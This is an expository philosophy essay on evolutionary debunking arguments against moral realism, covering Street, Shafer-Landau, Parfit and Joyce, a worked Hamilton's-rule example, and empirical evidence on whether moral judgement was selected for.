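# Were Normative Beliefs Adaptive, and Do Evolved Tendencies Settle Where Moral Reasoning Ends?

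## The evolutionary argument against moral knowledge, and the reply to it

An evolutionary debunking argument concludes from the evolutionary origin of moral beliefs that people lack justification for holding them, at least on one common view of what moral truth is. Kahane's *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (2011) observes that the worry behind such arguments is as old as the theory of evolution. In a passage from 1871, reprinted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, Charles Darwin imagined people who grew up under the conditions of hive-bees. Their unmarried women, like worker bees, would think it a sacred duty to kill their brothers. Darwin thought these people would still have some sense of right and wrong, but it would lead them to do things that actual human beings find appalling. The worry is that if conscience depends this heavily on a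 species' way of life, we have little reason to trust that human conscience leads to true moral beliefs.

Recent versions of the argument specifically target moral realism. In *Evolutionary Debunking, Moral Realism and Moral Knowledge*, Russ Shafer-Landau (2012) defends realism and breaks it into three claims: that people who sincerely call something wrong are expressing a belief rather than a desire or a feeling, that some of these beliefs are true, and that their truth does not depend on anyone's attitudes, even those of an idealised person who has thought everything through.

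The claim about attitudes causes the trouble, and it is easy to misread. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006), the best-known debunking paper, illustrates it with Hitler. Whether Hitler was morally depraved depends partly on his own attitudes, since he would not have been depraved if he had valued peace and human rights. Realists add that, given what he did value, he was depraved whatever stance anybody takes on the matter, now or after any amount of reflection. Antirealists can agree that Hitler was depraved and that people make moral mistakes. On one antirealist view, a person has a reason to do something if her judgement that she has it would survive reflective equilibrium, the process of adjusting her principles and particular judgements to one another until they cohere. She can therefore be wrong about her reasons, but the standard that makes her wrong ultimately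 comes from her own attitudes.

Street argues against realism about normativity in general, not just morality. Her argument covers all normative beliefs, meaning beliefs that something is a reason to act, is good or bad, or ought or ought not to be done. Shafer-Landau concentrates on moral beliefs, which are one kind of normative belief.

### Losing the support for a belief

Debunkers of this sort try to undermine our reasons for holding moral beliefs, not to prove those beliefs false. Katia Vavova (2014), in *Evolutionary Debunking of Moral Realism*, illustrates this with an everyday comparison. A wall looks green to you, so you believe it is green. Then an optometrist tells you that your tests suggest you are blue-green colour-blind. The wall looks just as green as before, and it could still be green, since the test results contain no information about walls. But its looking green no longer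 gives you good reason to believe that it is.

Epistemologists call news of this kind an undercutting defeater, which removes the support for a belief without showing that the belief is false. As McGrath puts it in *Undercutting Defeat*, the ground for the belief remains but no longer justifies it. If the decorator had told you that the paint was blue, you would have had a rebutting defeater, which counts directly against the belief.

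Vavova contrasts the optometrist with the traditional sceptic, who suggests that all your senses might be deceiving you but has run no tests. Most people dismiss the sceptic, but ignoring the optometrist would be foolish because the optometrist has evidence that something has gone wrong. Vavova advises debunkers to imitate the optometrist, which means they have to show that evolution has influenced moral belief in a way that makes error likely.

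### Street's dilemma

Street begins by observing that people in very different times and places tend to think that they have reason to do what helps them survive, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, that they should return good treatment, and that deliberate harm is a reason to shun or punish whoever did it. A creature could have the opposite values. It might count danger to its life as a reason to do something, or seek out those who had injured it. But it would soon get itself killed, and its values would not be passed on.

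Biologists have theories that fit much of the actual list. According to kin selection theory, helping relatives spreads the genes they share with the helper. According to the theory of reciprocal altruism, helping others benefits the helper when they help in return. Street adds that chimpanzees seem to feel inclined to do some of the same things, such as help a chimpanzee that has groomed them or shared food. She grants that culture, chance and reasoning have also shaped human values, and that the evolutionary story is speculative. Her argument is about what follows for philosophy if that story is roughly right.

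She thinks this leaves realists with a dilemma. They must either deny or assert a relation between the influence of selection and the moral truths they believe in.

If realists deny any relation between selection's influence on our values and the moral truth, then relying on those values is like setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides determine the boat's course. The boat might reach Bermuda, but the wind and tides have nothing to do with where you wanted to go, and it could end up in many other places. Similarly, selection pushed our ancestors towards whatever values helped them to reproduce, and if those happened to be the true ones, that was luck. Street thinks luck on this scale is extremely unlikely, and suspiciously convenient for the realist. Denying a relation therefore leads to the sceptical conclusion that most normative beliefs are probably mistaken. Realists may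 answer that reasoning can correct these beliefs, but Street replies that people can only test their normative beliefs against other normative beliefs, which selection has also shaped.

Realists could instead claim that evolution's influence on our moral judgements is related to moral truth. The natural way to do so is to propose that our ancestors did better because they could detect moral truths. This is a biological hypothesis, and Street argues that it is a worse explanation than a simpler one, that certain judgements were advantageous because of the behaviour they produced, whether or not they were true. Realists who take this option would therefore be relying on bad science.

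Antirealists face neither problem. They can accept whatever evolutionary history biologists settle on and understand moral truth as a function of the attitudes it produced. Street takes this as a case for antirealism, but the seminar handout *Applications in Metaethics* (2013) shows that the dilemma supports only a weaker conclusion, that either antirealism or scepticism is true. A realist could still hold that there are moral truths and give up any claim to know them. Shafer-Landau considers this position coherent but says it has "about zero appeal", which seems right for most realists.

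### Four premises, one of them about history

Debunkers rarely set out their reasoning step by step, so Shafer-Landau did it for them. By "moral faculties" he means whatever goes on inside people that leads them to the moral beliefs they have. In plain words, his reconstruction runs:

- **D1.** If moral realism is true, and evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties so that they produce some beliefs rather than others, then it would be a massive coincidence if those faculties were reliable.
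- **D2.** If their reliability would be a massive coincidence, and nothing independent confirms it, we have decisive reason to think them unreliable.
- **D3.** Nothing independent does confirm it. The only check is whether they have produced moral beliefs that we are already entitled to trust.
- **D4.** So if realism is true, and evolution has shaped our moral faculties in this way, we have decisive reason to think them unreliable.
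- **D5.** Evolution has thoroughly shaped our moral faculties in this way.
- **D6.** So if realism is true, we have decisive reason to think our moral faculties unreliable.

The argument needs only a few more steps to get from D6 to the loss of moral knowledge. People who can see that they have decisive reason to distrust a faculty are no longer entitled to the beliefs it gives them, and beliefs they are not entitled to are not knowledge.

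Shafer-Landau explains the thought behind D1 with an example. Someone tells you that the oceans contain exactly 5,422,000,000,000 fish. Then you learn that he took the figure from the United States trade deficit for 2011. You can dismiss his belief even though you don't know the right number, because the way he formed it has no discernible connection with how many fish there are. Debunkers think that if realism is true, people's moral beliefs are in much the same position as his belief about the fish.

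Independent evidence could support the fish-counter's conclusion, and D3 is meant to rule out such evidence for moral beliefs. Someone may reasonably keep a belief she acquired through brainwashing if evidence unaffected by the brainwashing also supports it. Moral beliefs seem to lack such independent support, since facts about what is the case do not by themselves establish what ought to be.

The evolutionary argument does not threaten every belief that comes from an evolved brain. False beliefs about tigers and cliffs tend to get people killed, so the beliefs about such dangers that helped our ancestors survive were mostly true. Vavova, in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision*, argues that morality differs because hardly anyone thinks it is only about maximising reproduction. She concludes that the argument threatens anyone who thinks morality is about more than that, realist or not.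 Beliefs about chemistry are safe for a different reason, which is that evolution never pushed chemists towards one view of chemical bonds over another. Shafer-Landau calls an influence "doxastically discriminating" when it pushes people towards particular beliefs. D5 is the claim that evolution has thoroughly influenced moral belief in this way.

D5 is the first premise that commits anyone to the view that evolution has actually shaped moral belief in the way described. Realists could accept D1 to D4 in full and lose nothing if it has not. D5 is therefore the natural premise for them to attack, and the reply examined here is to deny it, or at least not to grant it. Shafer-Landau spends most of his paper on D1 and tentatively suggests a way round D3, but he also judges D5 "far from well confirmed". Debunkers infer a prehistoric cause from the fact that many present-day moral beliefs look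 adaptive, that is, like beliefs that would have helped our ancestors to reproduce. Shafer-Landau repeats Derek Parfit's point that this does not show that people hold those beliefs because they are adaptive. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, realists likewise have no reason to concede at the outset that evolution has saturated moral belief, since they think that people may have reasoned their way to some of it.

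If debunkers are in the optometrist's position, then while D5 is unconfirmed they are still waiting for the test results. This is a real gap in their case, but Shafer-Landau admits that it leaves realists waiting nervously on future research. He also grants that, for all anyone knows, there is a reasonable chance that D5 is true, and a debunker could try to build a weaker argument on that chance alone. A reasonable chance of colour-blindness is a stronger reason for doubt than the sceptic offers but a weaker one than a test result, and it is not obvious how much it should lower anyone's confidence.

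The empirical dispute is unresolved. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science* raises empirical and theoretical doubts about the hypotheses of Street and of Richard Joyce, another leading debunker. But Hopster (2018), in *Evolutionary arguments against moral realism*, warns realists who deny the evolutionary premise that they remain open to empirical challenge.

### From selection to considered judgement

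D5 uses the word "shaped" to cover a good deal. Street's own account is more careful and separates two things people might mean by evolved values.

An evaluative tendency is an unreflective disposition to feel that something calls for a response, and it needs no language. Street's simplest example is a bird that feels some pull towards feeding its young. A more sophisticated example is a chimpanzee that experiences a threat to its offspring as demanding protection. A considered judgement is a normative belief that someone holds after reflection and can both state and question, such as "The fact that something would help my children is a reason to do it". Our ancestors had tendencies to look after their offspring long before anybody could form that thought, and Street describes the capacity for full judgement as a late addition to these tendencies.

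The difference matters because natural selection can only work on heritable traits. A trait is heritable, in the relevant sense, when genetic differences account for a significant part of the variation between individuals. Street finds this plausible for evaluative tendencies over much of evolutionary history. She finds it implausible for full judgements. Where people differ over whether one ought to help those who help one, the difference probably comes from culture or upbringing and hardly at all from genes. Selection therefore had its direct effect on the tendencies, and reached the judgements only through them:

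*natural selection → evaluative tendency → considered judgement*

Street supports the link between evolved tendencies and considered judgements with a claim about what would have happened otherwise. If our basic tendencies had been very different, she argues, our considered judgements would have been very different "in loosely corresponding ways". She asks readers to imagine that humans had evolved more like lions, with males who often felt that the situation demanded killing another male's offspring, and females who did not hold it against them. Humans would then presumably have judged infanticide differently. The example is persuasive up to a point. But Street expressly declines to describe how tendencies influence judgements, because she thinks her argument does not need it, and "loosely" leaves a lot of room for judgements to depart from tendencies. She also accepts that people can notice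 a tendency in themselves, ask whether there is reason to endorse it, and sometimes decide to fight it.

Joyce imagined a pill that makes whoever takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and then forget having taken it. Anyone who suspected that the belief came from such a pill would have to suspend it, since the pill bypasses thought entirely. Shafer-Landau stresses that selection works through tendencies, which incline people towards certain beliefs but leave them able to weigh evidence and argue. Other kinds of thinking might therefore correct for the inclination, a point he credits to William FitzPatrick, who also defends realism. Shafer-Landau concedes that the correction will fail if evolution has also distorted the beliefs people use to make it, but he objects that nobody has shown that evolution has done so.

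### Two questions

The chain leaves open two questions that are easily confused. The first is whether having normative beliefs helped our ancestors reproduce, or whether the tendencies alone would have been enough. The second is whether evolved tendencies settle what people conclude when they reason.

Whether normative beliefs were adaptive and whether evolved tendencies settle where moral reasoning ends are separate questions, as the Stanford Encyclopedia's treatment of moral judgement shows. Even if the capacity for moral judgement spread because it helped our ancestors cooperate, the content of people's judgements might be as free of evolutionary influence as physicists' beliefs about physics. If the capacity is instead a by-product of selection for something else, such as general intelligence, making moral judgements need never have helped anyone reproduce, yet evolved emotions might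 have steered those judgements from the start. Knowing that reasoning can overrule an evolved tendency would also not explain why humans have normative beliefs at all.

The question about reasoning matters more to Street's argument than the question about reproduction. She could accept that full normative beliefs did little for our ancestors' reproduction, since on her account they arrived late and selection acted on something more basic. She even allows that the conscious experience of one thing as calling for another may be an accidental by-product of the brain systems that selection favoured. Her argument requires only that selection greatly affected the content of people's judgments. The question about reproduction is more directly relevant to Joyce, who holds that people have moral concepts at all chiefly because of selection. Shafer-Landau replies that the same may be true of mathematical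 concepts, and nobody distrusts arithmetic for that reason.

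## What a normative belief adds to a motive

A bird that feels an urge to feed its chicks will feed them. If it also believed that their hunger was a reason to feed them, it would not obviously bring them any more food. The same might be true of a human ancestor who already wanted to keep her children alive. Natural selection favours a trait only if individuals who have it tend to leave more descendants than those who lack it. So anyone who thinks that selection gave people normative beliefs needs to explain how those beliefs helped ancestors who already had instincts and desires.

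In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), Derek Parfit, an Oxford philosopher who defended realism about reasons, gave reasons to doubt that normative beliefs helped in this way.

### Parfit's case

Parfit thought that some normative claims have intrinsic credibility, meaning roughly that they deserve belief on their own account, and that people can respond to this credibility when they think about the claims. In *Knowing What Matters*, Chappell (2012) quotes him as conceding that if our normative beliefs "were mostly produced by evolutionary forces", this would "count strongly against the view that we can respond to" their credibility. Chappell, also a realist, thinks Parfit should never have conceded this. Having done so, Parfit needed to show that evolution did not produce most of our normative beliefs, and he spent several pages trying.

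As a series of steps, his case runs roughly like this:

1. If evolutionary forces mostly produced our normative beliefs, that is a strong reason to doubt that we hold them because they are credible.
2. Many normative beliefs look adaptive, but this does not show that people hold them because they are adaptive.
3. To show that, one would have to show that having the beliefs helped our ancestors to reproduce, over and above the motives that went with them.
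4. Our ancestors already had strong motives to do much of what these beliefs recommend, such as escaping pain and feeding their children.
5. So the beliefs themselves probably brought little or no reproductive advantage, and selection for that advantage does not explain why people hold them.
6. Where a shared normative belief did help a whole community to survive, this does not by itself count against the belief.

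Parfit makes the points in steps 1, 2 and 6 on pages 534, 535 and 537. Steps 3 to 5 are a reconstruction of the doubt about reproductive advantage that connects those points.

Step 2 is hard to dispute. The belief that a certain mushroom is deadly is useful to anyone who lives where it grows, but people hold it because somebody once ate the mushroom and died. Biologists similarly distinguish what a trait does from what selection favoured it for. Mogensen (2014), in *Evolutionary debunking arguments in ethics*, gives the example of black-headed gulls, which quickly get rid of empty eggshells. The white lining of the shells attracts predators, so gulls that cleared them away had more surviving chicks, and biologists therefore say that the function of the behaviour is to protect chicks. Other traits have no such history and may have spread by chance in a small population, because the same genes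 also produced something useful, or as a by-product of a useful trait. Street herself warns against assuming that every trait is an adaptation.

Mogensen also explains why step 2 proves less than Parfit might like. Biologists distinguish proximate causes, which operate within an organism's lifetime, from ultimate causes, which belong to its evolutionary history, and a belief can have both. The mushroom-eater's death explains why the villagers believe what they do, and selection for creatures that learn from such deaths may explain it too. So even if thinking led someone to believe that she should care for her children, selection might still be part of the explanation. For instance, she might have found the thought so convincing because of a tendency that selection gave her.

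Steps 3 to 5 depend on comparing two ancestors who are equally afraid of falling, only one of whom also believes that the danger of falling is a reason to keep away from the cliff. Selection would favour the belief only if the believer did better than her companion, and it is difficult to see how she would, since both keep away from the cliff. Parfit's doubt is convincing in cases like this, where the motive is strong and little competes with it.

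One could resist the comparison by denying that the companion is possible. In *Evaluative Beliefs First*, Bramble argues that people care about or want things only because they think some things are of value, whereas many philosophers think that people first care about things and then come to regard them as valuable. If Bramble is right, an ancestor with no evaluative beliefs would not have wanted anything, so the beliefs would not have been redundant. But birds seem to want things. If they do, then on Bramble's view they have evaluative beliefs, and the term covers something much simpler than a belief its holder can state and question. If they don't, selection can evidently get chicks fed without wants. Bramble's view may be true of beliefs in some very thin sense, but it does not show that fully formed normative beliefs helped anybody.

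Step 6 is more awkward for Parfit. He wrote that if accepting certain normative beliefs made a community more likely to survive and flourish, this does not "as such cast doubt on the truth or plausibility" of those beliefs. Chappell finds it hard to see why selection between communities should be harmless if selection between individuals is so damaging, since moral facts play no part in either process. He suggests that Parfit may have expected competition between individuals to produce selfish norms, but replies that Parfit's complaint would then be about the content of the norms rather than their origin. Parfit's remark also limits the doubt about whether normative beliefs were advantageous, because if some of them helped communities survive, they were not useless to the people in those communities.

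### Tracking truths and linking responses

Street had already considered a quite different suggestion of Parfit's in her 2006 paper. She quotes him as saying that, just as selection gave cheetahs their speed and giraffes their long necks, in us it may have favoured "our ability to respond to reasons and to rational requirements". She treats this as a version of the tracking account, her name for the hypothesis in her dilemma that our ancestors did better because they could detect normative truths.

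Street's alternative is the adaptive link account, on which normative judgements helped because of what they led people to do. She compares them to the reflex that pulls a hand away from a hot surface and the mechanism that shuts a Venus flytrap on an insect. Each links a circumstance to a response that tends to help the organism. If you judge that someone's having helped you is a reason to help them in return, your judgement links being helped to helping back. People can reflect on and revise a judgement but not a reflex, yet Street thinks both have the same practical use from an evolutionary point of view.

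Street gives three grounds for preferring the adaptive link account. One is that it is more parsimonious, because it explains why the judgements spread without assuming any independent normative truths. A realist might fairly answer that she already believes in such truths for other reasons, so including them adds no new assumption to her view. But that does not make them useful in explaining why the judgements spread.

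Street also argues that her explanation is clearer than the claim that we evolved to perceive normative truths. An animal benefits from noticing a fire or a predator, but plenty of truths are of no use to it. Most organisms would gain nothing from detecting electromagnetic waves of the lowest frequencies, and growing and running the necessary organs would use energy. Street asks why perceiving normative truths would be useful, like noticing predators, rather than useless, like detecting these waves. Non-naturalist realists, who hold that normative truths are not natural facts and do not cause anything, have no obvious answer, since such truths cannot physically harm anyone. Realists who identify normative facts with natural facts start from a better position, because natural facts can affect survival. But they still have to say which natural fact makes it true that one should care for one's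 offspring, and why perceiving it helped. Street thinks it much simpler to say that ancestors who judged that they should care for their offspring tended to do so, and therefore left more of them.

Her last argument is that the adaptive link account better explains why people make the particular judgements they do. People have a deep tendency to think that they owe outsiders less than members of their own group, as one would expect if selection favoured helping relatives and those likely to return the favour. Defenders of the tracking account cannot explain this tendency by saying that people really do owe outsiders less, because many people now think that is false. They also cannot explain much about the judgements people never make. For example, hardly anyone thinks that an object's being purple is a reason to scream at it. On the adaptive link account, this is because screaming at purple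 things would have been useless or harmful, whereas defenders of tracking can only repeat that the judgement is false. They also need to explain why so many of the judgements they consider true happen to be ones that would have spread for their effects on behaviour alone.

Outsiders seem to be the best case for Street, because the two accounts lead us to expect different things about them. Her argument is also less risky than it may look, since the adaptive link account only has to be a better explanation than tracking, even if it is not right in detail. Mogensen and MacAskill (2022), in *Evolution, Utilitarianism, and Normative Uncertainty*, report that many philosophers now assume something similar, that if selection favoured an evaluative disposition, the truth of the associated beliefs is irrelevant to why it did so.

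Parfit ended up close to this position. In *On Parfit on Knowing What Matters* (2018), a reply to the third volume of *On What Matters*, Chappell quotes him as complaining that, on the evolutionary story, the same normative beliefs would have evolved "whether or not they were true". Someone who accepts this cannot also use the comparison with cheetahs to show that selection made our normative beliefs reliable. The comparison might still hold for reasoning in general. An ancestor who responded well to evidence about where the antelope had gone would have eaten more. If selection favoured that ability, people might later have used it to think about what they had reason to do, and their normative beliefs would then be a by-product. This reading at least makes the remark about cheetahs consistent with the doubt in *On What Matters*.

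In both of her accounts, Street assumes that making certain judgements helped our ancestors to reproduce, so Parfit's doubt applies to both. She is partly protected because she says that selection acted mainly on evaluative tendencies and that full judgements came late. But this also makes the doubt more pressing in one respect. If a chimpanzee's feeling that it must protect its young already links the threat to the response, a judgement with the same content isn't needed to link them.

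### Where desire wavers

In *The Evolution of Morality* (2006), Richard Joyce observes that people ordinarily take moral reasons to be categorical, which means that the reasons apply to you whatever you want. If you promised to help someone move house, you ought to turn up even if you have lost interest. Joyce hypothesises that natural selection favoured this way of thinking because it strengthened people's resolve to cooperate when doing so went against their desires and short-term interests.

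Suppose a neighbour shared his meat with you last month, and today he is hungry and you have a little food. Helping him is probably in your long-term interest, since you will need him again. But future favours are distant and uncertain, and you are hungry now. You may well like your neighbour and want to help him, and still eat the food yourself. If you also believe that you have to repay him, whether you feel like it or not, you have another reason to weigh against your hunger, and you may stop deliberating altogether.

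This is a good answer to step 4 of Parfit's case. Our ancestors had motives to cooperate, but also to cheat and to put things off. Step 4 looks right about pain and avoiding cliffs, but much less secure about keeping bargains. Street's list of widespread judgements includes some that would rarely have changed what anyone did, such as that you have reason to do what promotes your survival, and others that might often have done so, such as that you should return good treatment.

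Suikkanen (2023), in *Normative Judgments, Motivation, and Evolution*, extends the point from moral judgement to normative judgement in general. People often need to sleep, drink, eat and get to safety, and cannot do all of these at once. Suikkanen thinks they can form a plan by asking what they should do first and what second, and will be more efficient if they are then motivated to follow it. His example of cooperation is a hunt in which some people find the animals, others chase them to a particular place, and others release the traps. Everybody might want to release the traps, because that is the easy part. The hunters are all already motivated to eat, but that motive does not determine who takes which role. By discussing what each person ought to do, they can rotate the roles or give them to whoever is most suitable.

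Suikkanen does not offer this as proof that normative judgement is an adaptation. He says that the benefits give some reason to assume so, and then uses the assumption to argue about how judgements motivate people. That further question turns out to matter for Parfit's doubt. Suikkanen distinguishes three kinds of view:

- **Type A.** A judgement that you should do something consists at least partly of being motivated to do it.
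- **Type B.** The judgement and the motivation are separate, but the judgement can produce the motivation directly.
- **Type C.** The judgement can produce motivation only with the help of something else, such as a standing desire to do whatever you ought to do.

If a Type A view is correct, adding the judgement to an ancestor's existing motives necessarily adds some motivation, so step 3 does not compare a motive alone with the same motive plus a belief that has no effect on motivation. If a Type B view is correct, a person who judges that she should repay her neighbour may acquire a new motive. On a Type C view, the judgement motivates her only if she has a further desire, but selection could have favoured the belief and the desire together. The belief would be redundant in every case only if normative beliefs never changed what people were motivated to do, and few realists would want to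 defend Parfit by claiming that.

Normative beliefs sometimes fail to motivate. Suikkanen discusses Alfred Mele's case of a woman who has looked after a sick uncle for years because she believes she is required to. After her husband and children die in a plane crash, she becomes depressed. She may still believe that she ought to help her uncle, but she no longer has any motivation to do so. Suikkanen concludes that defenders of Type B views should say only that a normative judgement motivates people who meet some further condition, which the depressed woman does not. This weaker claim is enough for Joyce, because selection can favour a mechanism that sometimes fails if it works often enough to be beneficial overall.

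A harder question for Joyce is why selection would have used beliefs at all. If our ancestors' desire to cooperate was too weak, selection could have strengthened it. Part of the answer may be that selection works with whatever is available. Mogensen illustrates this constraint with whales, whose tails are horizontal, while those of fish are vertical. Horizontal tails give whales no special advantage in the water. They have them because they descend from land mammals that ran by flexing their spines up and down. Similarly, once our ancestors had language and could think about what to do, it may have been easier for selection to use these abilities than to adjust an old desire. A stronger desire to share might also lead people to share with cheats, whereas a rule can include exceptions, and people who have a rule in common can hold one another to it.

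These answers are plausible, but they are not evidence. Studies of animals, infants and twins have some bearing on whether anything like this happened. Culture might also explain much of what Joyce attributes to selection. Philip Kitcher, in *The Ethical Project* (2011), proposes that evolution gave humans altruism, language and the ability to give and obey commands, and that small groups then worked out their rules in discussion and trained their children to follow them. If so, normative beliefs could have been very useful even if selection never favoured genes for them, which returns us to Parfit's remark about communities.

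Joyce's hypothesis at least avoids Street's difficulty about the heritability of particular judgements, since it requires only that the capacity to think in moral terms was heritable. He allows that moral concepts may be innate even if particular moral beliefs are not. Taken alone, his hypothesis therefore explains why people have moral beliefs but does little to explain which ones they have.

### An illustration with numbers

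How much a belief would have to add depends on how well the motive already works. We can estimate this roughly using Hamilton's rule, named after the biologist W. D. Hamilton. Under this rule, selection favours helping a relative when *rb* is greater than *c*, where *b* is the benefit to the relative and *c* is the cost to the helper, both in units of reproductive success, and *r* is how closely they are related. For human full siblings, *r* is 0.5.

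Suppose, with figures invented for illustration, that helping a sibling brings a benefit of 3 at a cost of 1. Then *rb* is 1.5, and the net gain is 0.5 each time. The gain is the same whatever the helper believes about her sibling, even if she has no beliefs at all. Bees are an extreme example. FitzPatrick (2025), in *Notes to Morality and Evolutionary Biology*, explains that full sisters in a hive have a 75% chance of sharing a given gene, compared with the usual 50%. With the same benefit and cost, a worker bee would gain 1.25 by helping her full sister, though she presumably has no beliefs about duty. FitzPatrick cautions that many sisters in a hive are only half-sisters, because queens mate with more than one male.

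Suppose the human helper's affection leads her to help on 80% of the occasions when her sibling needs it. Her average gain per occasion is 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. If she also believes that she ought to help, and this raises the rate to 90%, her average gain rises to 0.45. Selection favours the belief only if this extra 0.05 exceeds what she loses per occasion by having it, including the energy her brain uses, the time she spends deliberating and any trouble the belief gets her into elsewhere.

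More generally, if the belief raises the chance of helping from *p* to *q* and costs *k* per occasion, selection favours it only when (*q* − *p*)(*rb* − *c*) is greater than *k*. The left-hand side varies a great deal with how reliable the motive was to begin with:

| Chance of helping from the motive alone | Chance with the belief | What the belief adds per occasion |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.005 |
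| 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.05 |
| 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.25 |

Parfit's doubt amounts to saying that our ancestors were mostly in the top row. Joyce hypothesizes that they were often nearer the bottom in matters of cooperation. The rule as stated covers only relatives. A bargain between strangers would need a different calculation, but the comparison between what the motive achieves and what the belief adds would be much the same.

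The belief could also do harm. Suppose the sibling would sometimes benefit by only 1. Then *rb* − *c* is 0.5 − 1, and helping loses 0.5. If the belief raises the chance of helping by 0.1 on these occasions too, the average loss is 0.05 each time. If these occasions are as common as those when help is worthwhile, the losses cancel the whole advantage. On the other hand, someone who can form normative beliefs can use the same ability in planning, hunting and bargaining, so the burden of having it might be spread over many more occasions. Nobody knows the real values, but the calculation shows that Parfit cannot conclude that the belief was no use because the motive was already there, without assuming that the motive was nearly always enough.

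The gain does not depend on whether the belief is true. The helper who thinks she ought to help her brother gains the same 0.05 if realists are right about what she ought to do, if they are wrong, or if there is nothing she ought to do. This is a small-scale example of the adaptive link account.

### Unexplained but not untouched

If Parfit was right after all that normative beliefs hardly ever added enough benefit to outweigh their disadvantages, selection for motives would explain why parents feed their children but not why they believe that they should. That belief might come from general intelligence, language or culture, or from an ability to recognise reasons, which Parfit thought we have. This would be a real difficulty for anyone who concludes that selection produced a belief just because it is what selection would have favoured.

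Evolved motives could still have shaped our normative beliefs even if selection did not favour the beliefs themselves. Suppose people with an inherited fear of snakes acquired the word "dangerous". Selection did not give them the word, but they would probably apply it to snakes very early, and they might go on applying it to harmless snakes for longer than the evidence warrants. Likewise, when people began to ask what they had reason to do, they would already have loved their children and resented those who harmed them. Street suggests that many of our normative judgements are conscious endorsements of tendencies we share with other animals. This could be true even if making those judgements never helped anyone to reproduce.

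Parfit's argument makes it easier to believe that evolved motives influenced our normative beliefs. In step 4, he claims that our ancestors had strong motives that matched their later beliefs. The more confident he is of this, the more he has to admit that evolved tendencies were already able to influence people's judgements when those judgements first appeared. He could reply that people came to believe they should care for their children because the belief is credible, and that they would have believed it whatever they had felt. But he would then need to explain why our beliefs about pain, survival and children match our evolved motives so closely. Beliefs that seem to disadvantage their holders fit this pattern less well and may support his reply better. For the beliefs that do fit, selection for motives alone would not explain why they exist, but the motives might still explain much of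 their content.

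## Evidence on whether moral judgement was selected for

Normative beliefs could have been useful to our ancestors without selection having produced them. Beliefs do not fossilise, so researchers have to rely on indirect evidence from other primates, babies, twins and comparisons between societies. This evidence bears on three quite different hypotheses:

- The content hypothesis is that selection favoured dispositions to value particular things, such as one's own children or the return of favours, and that these dispositions gave moral judgements much of their content. Street holds a version of this.
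- The capacity hypothesis, which Joyce defends, is that selection favoured the ability to make moral judgements, whatever they happen to be about.
- The by-product hypothesis is that selection gave people more general abilities, such as learning, planning and language, and that people used these to develop morality and pass it on to their children.

Machery and Mallon (2010), in a chapter of *The Moral Psychology Handbook*, likewise distinguish three versions of the claim that morality evolved. They think that two are fairly well supported but unlikely to have much philosophical significance, and that the third, which philosophers should care about, has no empirical support. According to *Evolution of Morality* (2016), they accept that a general capacity for normative thought evolved, but not that a specifically moral one did. A debunker who relied on the general capacity might undermine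 every normative belief, including those her own argument needs about what the evidence gives us reason to think.

Arvan (2021), in *Morality as an Evolutionary Exaptation*, defends a version of the by-product hypothesis. An exaptation is a trait that now serves a different use from the one selection first favoured it for. Arvan argues that moral thinking relies on capacities that evolved for various reasons, many of them unrelated to cooperation, and that people later used these capacities to cooperate by reasoning, learning and passing on social norms. On this view, people learn to think morally much as they learn to read sheet music or ride a bicycle, skills that require an evolved brain but that nobody supposes selection favoured.

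### Doubts about a special moral capacity

In *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments Meet Evolutionary Science*, Levy and Levy argue that the evidence supports neither Joyce's hypothesis nor Street's. They first object that Joyce's reasoning about the temptation to stop cooperating applies to much more than morality. Someone who needs to store food for the winter is tempted to eat it now, and would also benefit from believing she has reason to store it. Joyce's explanation therefore gives no reason to expect a specifically moral capacity rather than a general one.

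Levy and Levy point out that Street could welcome a general capacity, since she rejects realism about all reasons, but Joyce could not, because he does not want his scepticism to cover reasons for belief. They add that such a capacity might have evolved because it tracked the truth. For example, taking falling temperatures as a reason to expect bad weather helps you only if bad weather does tend to follow. Street could reply that an ordinary fact about the weather explains this benefit, so no independent truth about reasons is needed.

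Joyce also relied on the developmental psychologist Elliot Turiel, who argued that all children learn to distinguish moral rules from conventional ones at a young age. Children who draw this distinction think a moral rule, such as one against hurting people, is serious and holds whatever the teacher says, whereas a conventional rule depends on somebody's authority. Turiel and his students found that American children could draw the distinction at around age three. If children everywhere did so at the same age, that would be some evidence of an evolved moral capacity.

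Levy and Levy report that later studies found much more variation. In 1985, Richard Shweder found that Indians typically treated rules about food, sex, clothing and gender relations as moral, while Americans treated them as conventional. In 1993, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about unusual private acts, such as having sex with a shop-bought chicken before cooking and eating it. Brazilians judged this immoral, whereas Americans disliked it but considered it merely unconventional. In 2007, Daniel Kelly and colleagues found that people tended to think even the wrongness of whipping and slavery depended on what authorities allowed. In some studies, children did not distinguish moral from conventional rules until their late teens.

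These results are evidence against a universal boundary between morality and convention. They are weaker evidence against a universal capacity for moral judgement, since the Indian and Brazilian participants were clearly making moral judgements, just about more things. But if the capacity evolved to protect cooperation, it is odd that people so often use it to condemn private sexual conduct and breaches of etiquette.

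Brain imaging has not revealed a dedicated moral mechanism either. Jorge Moll and colleagues (2005) scanned people while they decided whether to support or oppose donations to charities working on issues such as abortion and the death penalty, and found that support and opposition involved different regions. Carolyn Parkinson and colleagues (2011) compared judgements about harmful, dishonest and disgusting acts, and found no region that was active in all judgements of moral wrongness and only in those. Finding a dedicated region would have been good evidence for Joyce, but not finding one is weaker evidence against him, as Levy and Levy acknowledge, because selection can give existing mechanisms a new function.

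Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, criticises a broader version of the capacity hypothesis, on which humans inherit mental mechanisms specifically for learning and enforcing norms, moral or otherwise. Its defenders point out that all societies have norms, that norms affect survival and reproduction, that children follow and enforce them early, and that people do so even when it leaves them worse off. Heyes thinks it is unclear why any of this would show that the mechanisms are innate. Reading, for example, is important in many societies, but it is too recent for us to have evolved a mechanism for it.

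Early development would be better evidence of selection if children understood more about norms than they could have learnt. Three-year-olds sometimes protest "No, it does not go like this!" when a puppet fails to copy an adult. Five-year-olds are more likely to help someone they have seen helping others. But by these ages, children have spent years watching how adults react to people's behaviour, and defenders of innate norm psychology have not shown that this experience is too little to explain how the children behave.

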